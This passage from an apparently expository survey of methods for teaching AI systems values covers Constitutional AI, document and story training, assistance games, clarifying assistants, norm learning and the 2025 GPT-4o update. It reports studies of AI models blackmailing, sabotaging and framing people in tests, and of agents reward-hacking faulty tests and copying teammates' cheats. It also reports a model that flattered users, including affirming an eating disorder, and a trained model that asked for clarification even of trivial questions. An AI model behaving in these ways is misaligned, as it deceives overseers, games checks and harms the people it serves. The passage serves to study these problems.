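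By contrast, Tice and colleagues found that documents added right at the end worked nearly as well as documents added throughout. The two kinds of text may work differently, since most of Tice and colleagues' documents describe what an AI did, while the comments are written in the assistant's own voice. In tests on the smaller model, comments in the third person had almost no effect on how well the model followed the principles. Timing mattered less for resisting jailbreaks, where late comments were enough.

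The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the example conversations later used to train the assistant were written in the same style as the comments. With ordinary examples, the assistant apparently didn't take on the character that pretraining had prepared for it. All these measurements come from the probabilities that the model gave to each option, because small models often avoid answering such questions. The model might act differently with real tools.

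### Constitutional AI

The comments in that experiment rely on an older idea, which is to write the principles down and have a language model apply them. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, called their short list of principles a constitution. The principles are instructions in plain English, such as to choose the less harmful of two answers. The method has two stages, the first using imitation and the second using reinforcement learning:

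1. The researchers start with a model that RLHF has made helpful, but that will also help with harmful requests. They ask it, for example, how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and it explains.
2. They show the model its own answer with a principle from the list and ask it to criticise the answer.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. They can repeat these two steps with other principles.
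4. They train a pretrained model to imitate the final versions.
5. The new model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests. A language model looks at each pair with one of the principles and picks the better answer.
6. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices, together with human comparisons of how helpful other answers are. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

Although people provided no labels about harm, crowdworkers judged the finished models less harmful than models trained by ordinary RLHF at a given level of helpfulness. The models also tended to explain their objections instead of dodging the question, which had been one of the aims. Too much reinforcement learning made them preachy and prone to stock reassurances, a mild case of the over-optimisation that affects other learned rewards.

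The principles can be short because pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs to apply them. Quixote could not have used the instruction "Choose the less harmful answer", because it had no information about harm beyond its plots. A language model can apply it to requests about wifi or poison without anyone defining harm for either. The method therefore depends on the part of the stories hypothesis that has held up best. It also depends on the judge's mistakes being tolerable, since the formula for noisily rational choice is now applied to a language model's choices instead of a person's.

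*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment that asked the public to write the principles for a language model. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles online and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution. Roughly half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment partly answers Moreno's point that choosing what a machine learns from is a political question, though a thousand people from one country is a small group to choose principles for users all over the world.

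Scheutz's group had also wanted explicit principles, but ones that a machine would consult whenever it acted. In Constitutional AI, people can read the list of principles, and researchers can change it without collecting new labels about harm. But researchers use the list to train the model, and the finished model can answer a request without consulting it, so correcting the list changes nothing until they train the model again.

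### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

After the blackmail results, Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an AI turns down a temptation much like those in the tests. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they trained on answers generated with instructions that led the AI to discuss its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, although the AI made the same kind of choice in both sets.

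Training was far more efficient with conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The AI itself has nothing to gain in these conversations. Training on 3 million tokens of them reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent, about as low as with 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI resists temptation. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view, much like the revision step in Constitutional AI. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent. This fits the complaint by Arnold and colleagues that behaviour is only part of what people judge.

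Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on synthetic documents and stories. Anthropic had used synthetic documents in 2025 to change what models believe, and the new ones described Claude's constitution and the character it sets out. The stories were openly fictional and showed an AI acting in line with the constitution, but were not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct. A larger mixture of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

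Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described how the AI stayed calm, set boundaries or dealt with criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether those details matter or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect.

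It isn't clear why fiction worked here after failing for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasons at length, whereas a companion added to *Huckleberry Finn* has a smaller part. Anthropic's models were also more capable, and Tice and colleagues had wondered whether theirs were too small to generalize from low-stakes stories to high-stakes decisions.

The disagreement with OpenAI about later training may be smaller than it looks, because the two groups trained for different things. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and good behaviour is more likely to survive training that also rewards it. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct mathematics and code.

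People discussing the LessWrong post *alignment pretraining could backfire* considered whether a model might come to resent this kind of training. One replied that developers can simply tell the model that the stories are synthetic, citing a 2025 experiment by Slocum and colleagues in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well the training worked. If that holds generally, labelling a story as fiction also won't stop a model from learning from the story's villain.

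Anthropic's stories also depart from Riedl's original plan, which was to use all of a culture's stories. Anthropic decided what character it wanted and had a language model write thousands of stories to match. The experiment is good evidence that stories can teach values to a machine, but the values came from Anthropic's constitution.

### When principles and examples disagree

Language models learn to describe a character more easily than they learn to behave like it. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a 2026 attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. The first models trained on documents became better at naming the intended values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks of work, training on documents improved results on most of the safety tests, while training on example conversations improved results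 on all of them.

The examples could also teach the model to overuse a behavior. To teach it to take the right amount of initiative, the researchers wrote conversations in which it sensibly asked for clarification. The model then began asking for clarification even of questions like "What is 1+1?" Google DeepMind suspects that a document works better if it also explains when a trait should give way to something else.

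Models can also quickly lose what they learn from documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents that presented animal welfare as something competent institutions consider. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison favoured the documents because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples.

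Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later examples contradict the documents a model was trained on. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes AI dispatchers that follow a charter for sharing work fairly among qualified crews, which does not mention cost. Another describes dispatchers that maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers trained each model on 190 million tokens of one set, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

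These examples recreate the basic problem of inverse reinforcement learning, because the behaviour fits two goals equally well. The documents determined which goal each model learned. When the researchers offered choices where the two goals conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit-trained model took the profitable option 92 per cent of the time. The documents served as a normative assumption, much as Armstrong had hoped language models' knowledge would.

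But it was a weak assumption. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that clearly favoured profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The reverse experiment reduced the other model's profitable choices to 46 per cent. In one sense the models responded sensibly, since all the examples that could distinguish the two motives favoured the same one. But 2 per cent of the examples in a real training set could easily be mistakes. The charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

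Documents were also a poor substitute for examples of individual rules. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent for the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent for a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

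In another test, a model trained on the charter wrote out its reasoning before choosing a crew. It often used the charter to narrow the candidates, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The hybrid agent that Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2017 would have applied the charter first and considered cost only among the crews the charter allowed.

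## Experiments in which machines learn from people and agents around them

Training on documents, demonstrations or comparisons determines most of a model's behaviour before anyone uses it. In an assistance game, the machine instead learns a person's goal while working with them. For nearly a decade after Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed assistance games, researchers tested them only in very small environments with fewer than 20 possible goals.

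### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved the assistance game to a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human player sees the plan of a house, and an assistant tries to help build it without seeing the plan. Each of the world's 11 × 10 × 10 positions holds one of ten block types (including air), and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible. The two players share a score, which goes up by 1 point for each block placed or removed correctly and down by 1 point for each mistake.

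The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to build almost nothing. This is probably because building loses points on average until the assistant has some ability to predict the plan. If an untrained assistant places a block that has a 40 per cent chance of being right, it scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, while doing nothing scores 0. Building improves the average score only when the chance is above one half. Under PPO, the assistant had to learn prediction and building at the same time, from a score that also depended on the human's moves.

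After several adjustments, the best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. A neural network reads the history of the game and estimates:

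- which type of block the plan has at each position
- what the human will do next
- which actions are promising for the assistant
- how many points the pair will earn from then on

A tree search uses these estimates to simulate sequences of moves and choose the assistant's next one. After each batch of practice games, the algorithm adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the real plans and the human's real moves. The trained assistant did just as well without the search, so extra computation during the game doesn't explain its advantage over PPO.

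In simulation, a model of a human player working alone completed 71 per cent of the house and placed or removed about 200 blocks. With AssistanceZero's help, it completed 80 per cent. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the human model placed or removed 158 blocks.

The assistant needed a simulated human to practise with, so Laidlaw and colleagues built eight and compared them with recordings of five real players. One tried to score points, with some randomness to approximate noisily rational choice. It predicted the players' moves very badly and worked too fast, finishing 99 per cent of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real players. Simulated humans that imitated the recordings predicted moves much better but worked too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best practice partners combined imitation with a search for high-scoring moves. Five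 players are a small sample, but the result counts against noisily rational choice as a literal description of people, even in a game where everyone knows exactly what they want.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, and after the player removed a single block, it removed the other extra blocks.

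The imitation-trained assistant was a fairly weak opponent. It first learned to predict 10,000 simulated building sessions, but then had only nine recordings of an expert helping someone to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and they thought raters would struggle to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They also pointed out that imitation alone can come close to RLHF for language models. However, InstructGPT's contractors clearly preferred the RLHF version. The experiment shows that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before, but not that they beat RLHF.

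Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train a chat model this way. Messages would be the moves, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another would use the description to judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since it would need the answers to score well. It would gain little by fooling the simulated person, because its score would depend on the real task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the person can't see, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs that the person would miss.

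### Language models that ask questions

Other researchers had already built something close to this. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small Llama model in conversations with another language model that played the user. The simulated user had a goal, such as a particular article or a working program, which the assistant couldn't see. Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF discourages questions because it rewards each reply on its own. Their method simulates several ways the conversation could continue after a reply and gives the reply their average score:

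score = success at the goal − penalty for length + engagement

In one example, the simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also deleted punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked about the user's requirements, and its final program passed every test.

Task performance rose by 18.5 per cent on average over the best untrained version, but from a low base. On difficult mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification of 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original. It also asked for clarification of 28 per cent of clear questions, up from 10 per cent.

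In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the training raised their satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. Simply instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

Like AssistanceZero, this method depends on the simulated person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant, changing only the simulated user. A language model told to play a user tends to cooperate and write tidy messages. Training with one raised an assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 69 to 89 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version 51 per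 cent of the time, no better than chance.

Suh and colleagues trained a simulator on messages from real users, then had another assistant practise with it. People preferred this assistant to the untrained version 58 per cent of the time. Using a larger model to simulate the user helped only when that model had learned from real messages. This experiment and the Minecraft one both support basing models of humans on recordings of people.

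#### Choosing which question to ask

An assistant also has to decide which questions are worth the person's time. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

(average result if the assistant asks and then acts) − (best expected result if it acts now)

They give the example of someone who wants a picture of a family having breakfast for a furniture catalogue. Suppose getting the table right is worth 8 points, getting the food right is worth 2, and the assistant has a 50 per cent chance of guessing each correctly. Acting now yields 4 + 1 = 5 points on average. Asking about the table yields 8 + 1 = 9, so that question is worth 4 points. Asking about the food yields 4 + 2 = 6, so it is worth only 1. The same reasoning gives the robot in the off-switch game a reason to wait for the human's decision.

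In practice, the assistant doesn't know these values and has to learn to predict them. Pranav and colleagues took detailed descriptions of images, split each into details, hid some and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked, and sometimes ran out of patience. After the conversation, the assistant wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

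The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. The trained assistant helped people match a reference image significantly better than the untrained one did, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. The task suits the method well because someone looking at a reference image can answer any question about it, while someone still deciding what they want may not be able to answer the assistant's questions.

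*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a related method that rewards questions for the information they gain, and shows how a poor simulator can distort those rewards. If the simulated user's answer contradicts its hidden intent, a good question can earn a low reward. In eight ambiguous cases, a simulator with 7 billion parameters answered consistently with the intent every time, while one with 3 billion did so only once. Assistants trained with the smaller simulator gave worse answers and missed more of the ambiguous questions.

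### Helping without inferring a goal

*AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", proposes an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions affect what happens later. This avoids asking questions, which interrupts people, and inferring goals from behaviour, which brings back the ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines empowerment as the mutual information between a person's action and the later state of the world, or how much the later state reveals about the action. Suppose someone in a corridor is equally likely to try any of four doors. If every door opens into a different room, the person's later position reveals which door they tried, which is 2 bits of information. If three doors are locked, the person usually stays in the corridor, and the average falls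 to 0.81 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would unlock the doors without needing to know which room the person wants.

The paper also proves that if people are noisily rational, their possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, and every state is reachable, then their empowerment over a long enough period sets a minimum for their average reward. Real goals aren't spread evenly, since most people have no use for most of the rooms in a building. Noisy rationality is again an assumption here, but only in the proof.

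The method did well in Overcooked, a game about preparing food in a shared kitchen. Each assistant worked with a simulated human, not a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points when the assistant was trained for empowerment, 69 when it acted at random, and 39 when it inferred the human's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen the differences were much smaller, with 8.4 points for the empowerment assistant and 6.0 for each of the others.

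People don't always want more options. The researchers give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then go to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might discourage them from having a child. The researchers also warn that someone could reverse the sign of the objective and use the same method to weaken a political opponent.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming. Coding assistants often suggest long blocks of code that start out right but then make a wrong assumption about what the programmer wants. Ellis and colleagues reason that a person has little influence while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a language model to estimate the probability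 of each continuation in existing programs, and trained the assistant to produce the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

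In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. The programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study was small and covered only two programming problems. The threshold rule is also a rough approximation of empowerment, because it measures how predictable the code is, not what the programmer can do afterwards.

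These projects keep different parts of the assistance game.

| Work | What it keeps | What it changes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | A hidden goal, a shared reward, and two players acting at once | The simulated human follows a fixed policy, so the pair don't work out a way of teaching together |
| Wu and colleagues | A hidden goal and rewards that depend on the whole conversation | The reward also includes engagement, which may not be part of the user's goal |
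| Pranav and colleagues | A hidden goal and a reason to ask about it | The person answers questions but doesn't work on the task |
| Ellis and colleagues | A person and a machine working on the same task | The machine has no beliefs about the goal and no reason to ask |

None of these experiments gave the person an off switch. They test the assistance game as a way to make machines helpful, but not the claim that uncertainty about the goal would keep a machine under human control.

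### Learning a rule from other people's reactions

A helpful machine also has to follow the rules of the group it joins, and groups seldom write all of them down. Language models contain much information about common norms, so a fair test of whether they can learn new ones must use rules they could not have learned from their training text.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 such rules and put language models into simulated cafés, shops and cinemas where everyone else already knew them. Some rules banned an exit door, some required people to queue in a zigzag, and others reserved seats for people with a certain colour of shirt. Each model had an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Anyone who broke the rule got a red X that everybody could see for one step. After 200 steps, the model had to complete new errands using whatever it had concluded about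 the rule.

Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its errand without breaking the rule 55.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 per cent, while the small open models scored close to zero. The errands were easy, since Claude completed almost all of them. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. People scored 88 per cent, which shows that the task is possible. But that figure counts only the best performance on each rule, so it is weak evidence of how well a typical person would do.

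At every step, the model wrote down its guess at the rule. These guesses improved most after the model got a red X, less after someone else got one, and hardly at all after others followed the rule. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it mustn't move within six squares of anyone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves without punishment, but it didn't revise this guess until one of its own moves got a red X. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

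The design may explain part of this weakness, because the models had a permanent record of violations but could look back at only the last ten steps of ordinary behaviour. However, they also learned less from other agents' violations, which stayed in the record. Training a small model on some of the rules raised its score on unfamiliar rules of the same kind from 0 to at most 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

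In *Reading the Room* (2026), by Wynn, Satija and colleagues, two established agents discuss difficult exam questions and share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because" or using more than 400 words. A newcomer that breaks the rule is punished with the reply "No response." It has an incentive to learn the rule because the others' reasoning helps it answer the questions.

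Given only a record of its last ten discussions, the newcomer mostly failed to follow the rules and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the exam questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that analysed the discussions and edited the newcomer's messages to fit the rule. This helped considerably, but the results varied widely across the 48 rules and depended on which language model did the editing.

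Wynn and colleagues next gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. One might write entirely in lower case, for example, while the enforced rule was to include a smiley face. The components that were better at following the rule also copied more of the quirks. Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside, so they gave it one by limiting messages to 200 words and adding quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Even the component that had been best at following rules kept copying, and its accuracy and rule-following each fell by more than half. Experiments have found that young children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside.

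### Cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) seems to show the opposite of NormGym, because its agents learned very quickly from what others did. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly.

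When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone's work. The teams that stayed honest may also have had problems that were harder to cheat on. In a better-controlled experiment, Vaid planted accepted cheats in the record and varied only how many there were.

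| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but one model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't show it. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

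Disapproval after the fact only partly deterred cheating. When agents read in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

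Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. After it began, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

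### Copying a method and inferring a rule

GPT-5.6 Sol ignored 173 unpunished moves in NormGym but became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments. Differences between models can't explain this contrast, since the same model took part in both. The tasks differ in what the agent has to learn. In Vaid's experiments, a teammate's code shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, and the agent only has to copy the approach. In NormGym, any single move reveals very little, so the agent has to work out an invisible boundary from many moves that stay inside it, then apply it somewhere new.

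Vaid considers two explanations for the spread of cheating. An accepted cheat may serve as permission, or it may supply a method that works. Both seem to matter. Agents copied the same code at different rates when only its label changed, which supports the permission explanation. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, which is easier to explain if they were using the code as a method. *Reading the Room* offers similar evidence, because its agents copied visible habits whether or not anyone enforced them. In all three experiments, other agents' punishments had less influence than they should have.

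Li and colleagues gave all the other agents in NormGym an extra habit that nobody enforced, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule. But they tested this only on the eight rules the model had already learned perfectly, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

The experiments also differ in what counts as good behaviour. NormGym rewards an agent for discovering what a group enforces and conforming to it. In Vaid's teams, the group's record showed approval of cheating, so an agent that conformed would break its instructions. The thieves in ShopWorld posed the same problem. Arnold and colleagues proposed explicit principles as a remedy. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating, but it was only a sentence in their instructions, and nothing forced them to apply it before choosing what to do.

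## What deployed systems use

The rule against cheating in Vaid's experiments was one sentence in the agents' instructions. The companies behind today's assistants also write rules for their models, but they use those rules in training as well. Their published documents describe a training process with more steps than InstructGPT's, and it includes parts of several proposals from the 2010s.

### The ingredients

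OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), published after the company withdrew an update to ChatGPT, describes its training unusually plainly. OpenAI first trains a pretrained model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI rates the answer using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. InstructGPT, by contrast, had one reward model fitted to contractors' rankings.

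Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes similar training. The pretraining data include web documents, code, images, audio and video. Later training used instruction data, human preferences, and material on reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The card also lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". It does not define the critic, which is presumably a model that judges answers, as in Constitutional AI.

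The theorem-proving data have no counterpart among the five proposals. A program can check a formal proof, so the reward need not depend on anyone's opinion. In this respect, the newest part of the recipe resembles the training of the Go and Atari programs of the mid-2010s, which had clear scores to maximise. It can make a model better at mathematics, but checking proofs provides no information about what people value.

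These documents list what went into training but not how much of each. Google does not disclose how many human comparisons it used, who made them, or how much weight the critic's judgements had. Its July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026) describes the later stages in the same words as the November 2025 card. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of the architecture.

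Companies can also leave something important out of the documents they publish. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values, which was not in the instructions that Anthropic gives the model at the start of a conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the description in training, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic published the full version in January 2026. Companies' published documents are therefore good evidence that a company uses a method, but a method's absence from them is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

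### Written principles

The document Weiss found succeeds the short list of principles from 2022. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is more than 35,000 tokens long. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank answers. Both uses continue the approach of Constitutional AI. The new version relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

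Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, and it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" without translating them into technical terms. Anthropic explains that it uses ordinary moral language because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts, given the role of human writing in its training. Riedl and Harrison made a similar assumption about stories in 2016.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it introduced in May 2024 and revised heavily in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says it defines how the company wants its models to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's platform rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, and then requests from the user (Maginative,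 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*). For example, if a cooking website tells the assistant to discuss only food, the assistant should decline a visitor's question about tax. If the website tells the assistant to do something OpenAI's rules forbid, the assistant should refuse.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the spec as a five-level chain of command with two sets of specific rules, one for safety and one for performance. He calls this structure deontological, meaning it rests on duties rather than predicted results.

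A chain of command gives a different reason for deference than the off-switch game does. In the game, the robot waits for the human because the human's decision contains information about the goal, and it stops waiting once it is sure enough of the goal. In a chain of command, a higher-ranking instruction applies however sure the model is. Anthropic's constitution similarly puts safety ahead of helpfulness, and safety includes not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI.

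Both companies' approaches are therefore closer to the built-in obedience Carey recommended than to deference that depends on uncertainty. But Carey wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could check rigorously. A model learns the chain of command in the same training as everything else, and nobody can yet inspect the trained model and confirm that it will obey. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

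### Which of the five proposals appear

Preference comparisons are the easiest to find in deployed systems. Google lists human-preference data, and Anthropic ranks answers using its constitution. OpenAI also compares models by asking users to choose between answers shown side by side. The raters now include ordinary users and language models as well as contractors.

None of these documents include Riedl and Harrison's procedure for turning plots into rewards. They retain only its underlying assumption that a machine can learn a great deal about human values from human writing.

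The constitution and the Model Spec contain explicit principles that people can read, criticise and revise, which is much of what Scheutz's group wanted. But the companies write these principles, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz wanted a machine to infer them from demonstrations. Claude's absolute prohibitions resemble the norms in Arnold and colleagues' hybrid agent, but that agent applied its norms in a separate step every time it acted, while Claude has to learn to give the prohibitions priority.

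Neither OpenAI's 2025 account nor the Gemini 3 Pro card mentions IRL or assistance games. Both companies infer a reward from human choices, which is the part of IRL that RLHF inherited. The assistance game's central idea, a machine that is unsure what the person wants and acts accordingly, is much harder to find in their descriptions of training.

The companies also express uncertainty. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". A few days later it wrote that "defining the correct set of reward signals is a difficult question" and that each signal has its quirks. In inverse reward design, the robot itself would treat such signals as imperfect evidence of what its designers want. In OpenAI's account, the staff are the ones who are uncertain.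 They choose the signals and set their weights, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

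The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Another change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes reward answers for agreeing with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

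Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 7.2. If the main signal has only 70 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.6 to 7.1. The flattering answer can therefore win without anyone deciding that flattery is good, and without any change in the main signal's scores.

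OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

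OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. It watched early usage and users' reactions over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' liking for flattery would have affected both the trial results and the reward. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by something other than immediate approval.

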